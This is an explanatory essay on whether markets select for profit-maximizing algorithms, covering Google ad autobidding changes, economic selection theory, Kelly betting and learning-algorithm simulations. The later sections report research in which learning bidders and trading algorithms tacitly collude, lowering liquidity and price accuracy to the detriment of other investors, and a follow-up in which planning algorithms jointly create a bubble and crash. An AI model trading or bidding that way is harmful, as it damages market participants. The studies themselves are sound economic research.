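Google tells advertisers in *Frequently asked questions about changes to Target-based bid strategies* that a more demanding target will probably affect their daily spending. Bids respond to a new target in real time, but Google recommends waiting one or two conversion cycles before judging the results. A conversion cycle is the time customers usually take to buy after clicking. PPC Land's *Google Ads gets promotion mode and a major bidding overhaul this August* (2026) mentions cycles of two to four weeks in specialized business markets. An advertiser in such a market that sets a more demanding target could lose impressions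 within minutes but need up to two months to learn what they were worth.

Google's Smart Bidding Exploration feature lets an advertiser loosen its target by accepting a somewhat lower return on less familiar searches. Google reports that campaigns using it get 19% more conversions on average, from 18% more categories of search query. The figures come from Google's internal data for one month in spring 2025. They don't show how far returns fell, so the extra conversions may have been worth less than they cost.

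If we take the 19% at face value, and one of two advertisers with equal conversions gains that much by loosening its target, the other's market share would fall from 50% to about 46%. But the theory gives no reason to expect another 19% gain the following month. A tighter target lowers volume once, whereas the odds formula describes a difference in growth rates that continues indefinitely. For that difference to persist, the advertiser with the looser target would have to make more money and reinvest it, and in the first table it makes less.

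A tight budget also reduces volume, but it tends to exclude the least attractive impressions. 97th Floor's *Google just changed how it spends your ad budget* gives the example of an advertiser with a target of $100 per sales lead that was paying $70 because its small budget limited Google's software to the most promising auctions.

### Why advertisers keep their limits

An advertiser that removes its limits can lose money on every extra sale. A shop that keeps 40 cents of each dollar of sales after paying for the goods needs $2.50 of sales per dollar of advertising to break even. If a rival with the same margins accepts $2, it will win more impressions but lose 20 cents on each dollar it spends to get them. The rival can gain market share only as long as its owners cover its losses, so a return target can help a firm survive.

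A missed impression also costs the advertiser nothing directly. If an autobidder leaves $200 unspent, the advertiser can use it next week or on another platform. A market maker, by contrast, loses money when it loses a race to cancel its quote.

Losing an auction also gives no one much reason to replace the autobidder. Google supplies the same software to competing advertisers, so when one customer's target keeps its bid too low to win, another Google customer may win the impression. The first customer is unlikely to switch to other software over the loss, because Google kept to the limits it set, though it might switch if Google ignored them.

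Google earns more when its customers spend more, so it would generally like them to choose larger budgets and easier targets. But customers would be reluctant to let a program spend their money without a limit, and Google promises to always respect daily and monthly budgets. Limits that customers insist on can therefore survive even when the company running the software would profit from weaker ones.

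### What happens when a target becomes exact

Advertisers' control over the limits also depends on how the platform interprets them. On August 17, 2026, Google began changing how its software treats campaigns that have a return target but a budget too small to buy everything that meets the target. Google's *Changes to target based bid strategies* gives the example of a campaign with a target of $10 per conversion that has been paying $5. If the advertiser does nothing, the cost per conversion will move toward $10.

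In an invented example, a market offers 200 conversions a day at $5 each and 200 at $15 each, spread evenly over the day. The old software buys the cheaper conversions first. The new software buys equal numbers of both, which keeps the average cost at $10.

| Daily budget | Conversions before the change | Average cost | Conversions after the change | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 200 | $5.00 | 100 | $10 |
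| $2,000 | 267 | $7.50 | 200 | $10 |
| $4,000 | 400 | $10.00 | 400 | $10 |

The last column shows why Google made the change. Under the old system, raising the budget also raised an advertiser's average cost, often unexpectedly. Now the average cost stays near the target, and conversions rise in proportion to the budget. The change does not affect campaigns that can already buy everything within their target, as the bottom row shows.

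But an advertiser with $1,000 gets half as many conversions. The old system was solving the standard problem, in which the return has to be *at least* the target. Ginny Marvin, who represents Google Ads to advertisers, wrote that the new system tries to keep the average equal to the target. SatisfIA makes the same distinction between "at least" and exact targets, but here the customer benefited from the maximizing that an "at least" target allows.

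Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Ads Makes Changes To Bidding For Campaigns Limited By Budget* (2026) predicted that the update would cost advertisers more. Marvin replied that a campaign already spending its whole budget would not spend any more. Both can be right, since the advertiser in the top row spends the same $1,000 but pays twice as much per conversion. Google could sell other advertisers the impressions that this one no longer buys.

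Advertisers can avoid the change by lowering their target to $5, and Google began providing a tool for this on July 6. The tool doesn't adjust targets automatically and recommends no new target for campaigns with fewer than seven conversions, so the cost falls mainly on advertisers who don't pay attention. According to PPC Land, practitioners were still debating how many campaigns beat their targets on purpose and how many had targets nobody had updated. Google's *Bidding and budgeting updates to scale your growth* said the change would take a few weeks to reach everyone, so there has been little time to measure its effects.

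Google also encourages advertisers to loosen their budgets. It recommends a daily budget comfortably above average spending, and its 2026 announcement promotes budgets that "capture demand, not cap it". An advertiser that follows this advice will seldom reach its budget, so the return target becomes nearly the only limit on what the software buys.

### The bidding agents of 2025–2026

Newer tools let advertisers loosen their limits temporarily or leave more decisions about them to the software. Google's promotion mode, which entered testing in June 2026, lets an advertiser schedule a lower acceptable return and extra daily budget for a sales event, after which the usual settings resume. Campaign total budgets let the software divide a fixed sum over days or weeks. Google found that advertisers using them changed their budgets by hand 66% less often than those with daily budgets. Google is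 also testing "journey-aware bidding", which learns from phone calls, forms and newsletter sign-ups that come before a sale.

Meta's Advantage+ automates more of the campaign, including the choice of audience and the division of the budget. In the July 2026 call, Li said that purchases from Underneat, an Indian clothing brand, rose 13% after it adopted the system. Meta chose this example, and the brand turned on several automated features together, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from better bidding.

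In the same call, Meta described language models that predicted which ad would suit each person and helped businesses make ads, a different job from an autobidder's. In early tests on Instagram, using language models to understand people's preferences raised conversions in apps by 1%. Better predictions can change who wins an auction even if every advertiser keeps the same budget and target, because the autobidder sets its bid by multiplying the predicted value.

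## Whether selection acts on aims or on speed and capital

An advertiser's share of impressions reflects its predictions as well as its aims. Trading records are even harder to interpret because they show what each account bought and sold, but none of the trading datasets described so far records what an algorithm was set to achieve. The firms that took the most orders may also have been the fastest or the richest, and either advantage could explain their success.

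### What a clean test would need

To isolate the effect of aims, a researcher would give several algorithms the same speed, information and capital, assign their aims at random, and see which gained share. Real trading firms differ in all four respects.

Trading behavior is a poor substitute for a record of an algorithm's goal. An account that never holds more than 200 contracts may have a strict risk limit, or its strategy may never have called for more. One that stops trading at noon after a good morning may have reached its daily target or run out of opportunities.

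The faster connections sold in Stockholm are the closest thing to an experiment, but they varied speed rather than aims. Baron and colleagues also note that some buyers may have been better able than others to turn a better connection into faster trading, so skill could account for part of the gain.

*The Limits of AI Trading* (Dou, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a test of aims by comparing human traders with learning algorithms that have no market power and no information advantage over them. But this comparison varies who is trading, whereas a test of aims would give identical algorithms different objectives.

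### Do markets select for profit?

Economists have long argued about whether competition leaves only the firms that maximize profit. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, Alchian (1950) claimed only that firms with positive profits survive and firms with losses disappear, whatever their owners were trying to do. A firm only has to do better than its actual competitors, because the prize goes to "the relatively fastest, even if all the competitors loaf". On this view, an algorithm with a bounded aim can last indefinitely as long as it covers its costs and its rivals are no better.

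Alchian also doubted that "maximize profit" is a usable instruction when the future is uncertain. If one plan has a higher average profit and another has a narrower range of outcomes, neither is simply the maximum.

Luck can also keep a firm going for a long time. Alchian borrowed an example from the mathematician Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss a coin every second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the winner of the first toss is no longer ahead. About a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years, and their leaders would look very skilled. Researchers who study surviving firms therefore need to know how many others started.

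Milton Friedman went further in 1953, arguing that natural selection among firms helps to justify the assumption that firms maximize profit. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) reviews later theoretical work on this argument. It holds in a model by Nelson and Winter where prices are fixed, all firms have the same technology, and firms grow by reinvesting their earnings, so the most profitable firms grow fastest and take over the market.

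It breaks down once those assumptions change. Dutta and Radner studied firms that maximize the expected dividends they pay their owners. Such a firm keeps only a limited reserve and pays out the rest, so a long enough run of losses eventually bankrupts it. A firm that aimed to survive would keep more. Blume and Easley themselves showed that when prices respond to which firms are growing, the ranking of firms by profit can keep changing, and inefficient firms can drive out efficient ones. In the E-mini, too, the most profitable group was not the same every month.

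### Betting too little and betting too much

The theory of growth-optimal betting shows how much an algorithm loses by holding back. Suppose a bettor has a 55% chance of winning each even-money bet and always stakes a fraction f of its wealth. A win multiplies its wealth by 1 + f and a loss by 1 − f, so its long-run growth per bet is

g = 0.55 ln(1 + f) + 0.45 ln(1 − f)

Growth is highest where 0.55/(1 + f) = 0.45/(1 − f), which gives f = 0.10. This is called the Kelly rule.

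| Stake | Average profit per bet | Long-run growth per bet | Median wealth after 1,000 bets, starting with $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of wealth | 0.5% | 0.38% | about $43,000 |
| 10% of wealth | 1% | 0.50% | about $150,000 |
| 20% of wealth | 2% | −0.01% | about $870 |

The bettor staking 20% has the highest average profit and the worst typical result, because a few enormous winners pull up the average. The cautious bettor grows about 0.126 percentage points a bet more slowly than the Kelly bettor, so its relative wealth halves in

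ln 2/0.00126 ≈ 550 bets

The boldest bettor's relative wealth halves in about 135 bets, so staking twice the best amount reduces growth about four times as much as staking half of it. A bettor that maximized its expected wealth would do worse still. It would stake everything each time and have a 0.25% chance of having any money left after ten bets.

A limit set as a percentage of wealth can therefore help a trader that would otherwise take too much risk. A limit in dollars is more restrictive, because it doesn't rise as the trader gets richer. A bettor that never stakes more than $50 gains an average of $5 a bet, so it would have about $6,000 after 1,000 bets. But if nobody will accept a bet of more than $50, the Kelly bettor can't do any better. Latency arbitrage is closer to this case, because the supply of out-of-date quotes is limited.

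### When traders set the odds

In a financial market the odds are prices, which depend on the traders' own bets. According to Blume and Easley's survey, their 1992 work showed that such a market selects for the rule that gives the highest expected growth in a trader's share of wealth. If only one trader uses such a rule, that trader eventually owns everything. One such rule is to save at the highest rate of any trader and divide the money according to the true probabilities. Other rational rules grow wealth more slowly, and traders who use them can lose out to traders whose rules fit no consistent goal.

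Caution is less of a disadvantage when traders choose how much to save. In *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, Blume and Easley (2006) examined complete markets, in which people can trade claims on every possible event. Survival in these markets depends only on how accurate a trader's beliefs are and how patient it is, not on its attitude toward risk. The cautious bettor above lost ground because its saving was fixed and the odds stayed favorable however much anyone won. In Blume and Easley's economy, both saving and the odds can adjust.

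Blume and Easley found that selection for accurate beliefs can fail in incomplete markets, and real markets are incomplete. For example, over-optimistic traders may push an asset's price so high that better-informed traders sensibly spend more now and save less, which shrinks the better-informed traders' wealth. In later work on asset prices, Blume and Easley add that even in complete markets, their earlier conditions for survival were necessary but not sufficient.

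These theorems describe how wealth accumulates, but they don't account for reaction time. They concern beliefs, patience and attitudes toward risk, so they don't directly cover an algorithm that has accurate beliefs but stops early because of a profit target. Still, they make it hard to argue that markets always favor the trader that pushes hardest for profit.

### Learning bidders

Simulations can give competing algorithms the same speed, information and capital. In *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022) had two identical programs bid against each other a million times, and repeated the experiment 1,000 times for each auction format. The item was always worth 1 to both programs, and they could bid from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05.

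Each program used Q-learning, a simple form of trial and error. It keeps a score for every possible bid and usually makes the bid with the highest score, but occasionally tries one at random. After each auction it updates the score of the bid it made:

new score = 0.95 × old score + 0.05 × (profit + 0.99 × highest score)

The last term represents future profits. The scores start higher than any bid could earn, so the program tries every bid before settling down.

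In second-price auctions, both programs learned to bid 0.95. In first-price auctions, the average price was only 0.24. The programs ended up making equal bids, and each won half the time. Each therefore earned about 0.38 per auction under the first-price rule and 0.025 under the second-price rule, so bidding low was very profitable as long as both did it.

The programs could not communicate and kept no record of each other's bids. Suppose both bid 0.20 until one tries 0.25 and starts winning every auction. The other, now losing, tries different bids and eventually matches it. Each then wins half the auctions again but pays more. Their scores for 0.20 still reflect the period when they split the auctions at that price, so both tend to drift back down. In a second-price auction, the winner doesn't pay its own bid, so it gains nothing by lowering it, and bids drift only upward.

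Banchio and Skrzypacz then gave both programs the lowest bid that would have won, as Google does in its first-price auctions. Each program could now update the score of every bid, not only the one it had made. If a program lost at 0.20 and moved to 0.25, its updated scores reflected that 0.20 would still lose, so it had no reason to go back. Bids rose to about 0.90. The better information made the bidding much more competitive, although the programs' goal had not changed.

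Other researchers have found that the low bids depend on how the simulation is set up. *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* traced them to the starting scores. *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* (2023) found that with basic Q-learning, the payment rule had a negligible effect on revenue and the number of bidders mattered more. Second-price auctions earned more with two learning methods that were more sophisticated than basic Q-learning, while first-price auctions earned more with budget-pacing programs. When real exchanges switched to first-price auctions, display-ad prices showed no sign of a collapse like the one in the original simulation.

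### Would an aggressive bidder break this up?

Banchio and Skrzypacz tested two kinds of added competition. Adding a third learning bidder made low bids harder to sustain, but they returned when the programs gave more weight to future profits. When an outsider bid at random between 0 and 1, the two programs mostly bid 0.60 or 0.65, although 0.50 would have been more profitable. Neither test included an entrant that deliberately bid high to take the others' business. Banchio and Skrzypacz also left open what would happen if the bidders used different algorithms.

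Suppose the two incumbents each bid 0.25 and earn 0.375. An entrant bidding 0.30 wins every auction and earns 0.70 until the incumbents respond. Banchio and Skrzypacz found that their programs are good at learning the best reply to a fixed bid, so the incumbents would probably soon bid 0.35. If the entrant keeps outbidding them, all three end up bidding 0.95 and earning 0.017 each. If the entrant had also bid 0.25, each would have earned 0.25.

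So the entrant could easily destroy the incumbents' high profits, but it would keep the gain only if the incumbents gave up first. Who gives up first depends largely on who has enough capital to earn almost nothing for longer.

### Learning traders

A similar question arises when several traders know that a share is mispriced. Suppose two traders learn that it is worth $1.20 more than its current price, and every 100 shares they buy raise the price by 10 cents. Both pay the final price.

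| A buys | B buys | Price rise | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 300 | $0.60 | $180.00 | $180.00 |
| 450 | 300 | $0.75 | $202.50 | $135.00 |
| 400 | 400 | $0.80 | $160.00 | $160.00 |
| 500 | 400 | $0.90 | $150.00 | $120.00 |

The first row is best for the two together, but each could then earn more by buying extra. In the third row, neither can gain by changing its own order.

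In the last row, A buys more than would maximize its own profit. It earns $10 less than in the third row, but B earns $40 less. Since both make the same profit per share, whoever buys more earns more, and A's part of their joint profit rises from half to 56%. If growth depends on relative earnings, a trader that maximizes its own profit can shrink relative to one that sacrifices some profit to earn more than it does.

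In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) tested what learning algorithms do in this situation. In each period a new asset appears, and several informed traders know its value. Other people buy or sell for unrelated reasons, and some investors buy more when the price is low. A market maker sees only the total flow of orders and sets a price that balances the cost of holding a position against the cost of mispricing the asset. The informed traders all use Q-learning, and each decides how much to trade based on the asset's current value and the previous period's value and price.

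Dou and colleagues did not tell the algorithms to cooperate or let them communicate. Across a wide range of market conditions, the algorithms still learned to trade less than competitive traders would and made higher profits. This hurt the other investors, because the market became less liquid and prices less accurate.

The algorithms learned to collude in two ways. In one, there was little random trading and many investors bought or sold according to price alone, so the last price showed whether all the algorithms had limited their trading. They learned to keep limiting it after a modest price movement and to trade heavily after a large one. Any algorithm that traded more than the others therefore set off a period of low profits for all. Dou and colleagues call this collusion through "artificial intelligence".

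When there was a lot of random trading or few such investors, prices were a poor guide to what rivals had done, and the algorithms held back because of a learning error. Suppose an algorithm scores heavy trading at 10, which is correct, and cautious trading at 8. If it gives each new result a weight of 0.1 and heavy trading happens to lose 40, the score falls to

0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−40) = 5

The algorithm switches to cautious trading and seldom trades heavily again, so its score for heavy trading stays too low. A lucky profit of 60 would have raised the score to 15, but the algorithm would then have kept trading heavily, and later results would have brought the score back toward 10. These scores leave out the term for future profits. Only errors caused by bad luck last, a result that Dou and colleagues call "artificial stupidity".

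Like the bidders, every algorithm aimed to earn as much as possible, but an observer with only the trading records might have concluded that their aims were modest.

The restraint also depends on the type of algorithm. In a presentation for the European Central Bank's annual forum, Goldstein (2026) described follow-up work with algorithms that plan ahead. These algorithms learned to trade aggressively together to create a price bubble, and then to sell together, which caused a crash.

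### Would a better trader break this up?

All the traders in the main experiments used the same algorithm with the same settings, so the simulations don't show how a restrained algorithm fares against a different kind of rival. In the March 2025 version of the paper, Dou and colleagues concede that a superior algorithm could disrupt the collusion that comes from a learning error. But they think traders are unlikely to adopt one, because their rivals would have to upgrade too, and the resulting competition would leave them all with minimal profits. They therefore expect traders to settle on similarly basic algorithms.

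This argument is weak because each firm would still gain by upgrading first, and a newcomer has no collusive profits to lose. By the same reasoning, no one would have started the race for speed, which also cost every firm money.

The first kind of collusion is better defended, because the algorithms respond to heavy trading by trading heavily themselves. That would discourage members of the group from trading more, but it would not keep out an entrant that would accept ordinary competitive profits. The restrained traders would probably survive its arrival by trading more heavily.

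### Different instructions for the same model

Language models make it practical to vary only the goal. A researcher could give copies of one model the same money, data and reaction time, but tell some to earn as much as possible and others to stop at a target or stay within a risk limit. El and Zou's sales experiment did not assign competing goals.

A contest of this kind would have to run for a long time to distinguish the effect of the goals from luck. If the two bettors staking 5% and 10% of their wealth bet on the same events, the cautious one is still ahead about 38% of the time after 100 bets and about 27% after 550. The better strategy leads with 95% probability only after roughly 4,300 bets.

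Running more copies in the same market would add little evidence, because ten bold traders that all bought before the same rally show little more than one lucky trader would. The researcher would need to use separate periods or simulated markets and check that the models followed their instructions. Even a clear result might change with the mix of traders, since buying 450 shares pays well against a rival that buys 300 but poorly against one that buys 800.

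### Speed, capital and the goals behind them

The best direct evidence is for selection on speed. It comes from the Stockholm upgrades, because the firms' aims presumably did not change on the day they got faster connections. The Swedish data also show no sign that tight position limits were a serious handicap.

The argument that selection acts on capital has more support in theory than in the trading records. Firms with more capital can outlast rivals in a price war, and firms that reinvest accumulate capital faster. One searcher on Arbitrum blamed Wintermute's dominance on its money. But in races for out-of-date quotes, a firm needs little capital for each trade, and more capital doesn't make its message arrive sooner.

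The strongest reason to think that aims matter is that firms don't get their speed at random. A firm that wants every available krona has more reason to pay for the fastest line than one that is content with a fixed return. Baron and colleagues also point out that each firm that gets faster makes its competitors relatively slower, so a few ambitious firms can raise the amount that all firms must spend to stay competitive.

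If a firm's aim affects its earnings through its speed, a study that controls for speed will miss that effect. Suppose five of ten firms maximize profit and five aim for a target. Four of the maximizers buy fast lines, but only one of the others does. A fast firm earns 26,000 kronor a day and a slow one 11,000, roughly what Baron and colleagues estimated for firms inside and outside the top five.

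| | Fast firms | Slow firms | Average revenue (kronor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximizers | 4 | 1 | 23,000 |
| Firms with a target | 1 | 4 | 14,000 |

Firms with a target earn exactly as much as maximizers of the same speed, so a regression that includes speed would show no effect of aims. Overall, though, the maximizers earn 9,000 kronor a day more, entirely because their aims led them to buy more speed.

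The existing data can't rule this out, but there are reasons to doubt the effect is so large. Baron and colleagues suggest that slower firms may put their computing power into analyzing news and order flow, which a maximizer might do too. Firms with modest aims may also buy speed to protect their resting orders. And if firms spend most of what they win on the race itself, as in Budish and colleagues' model with free entry, the maximizers gain revenue but little profit to fund growth.

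The type of bound also matters. A firm satisfied with a 10% return may never buy the fast line, while a firm with a strict position limit but no limit on its profits has a strong incentive to buy one. In advertising, a return target directly limits how many impressions an autobidder buys, rather than limiting them through speed.

Researchers could test whether selection acts on aims or on speed at an exchange that made small differences in speed worthless, for example by adopting short batch auctions. If firms with profit targets had been losing market share and then recovered it, their targets had probably been hurting them by making them slower. If they kept losing share, the targets themselves would be a more likely cause. Researchers would need to know the firms' targets and follow the same firms before and after the change.

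The third reading is also about the aims of firms, because people at the firm decide whether to pay for a microwave link. An owner who wants unlimited profit can give the fastest available line to an algorithm with a strict risk limit. The algorithm's own aim would determine its speed only if the firm let it choose its own equipment or set its budget according to how hard it pursued profit.
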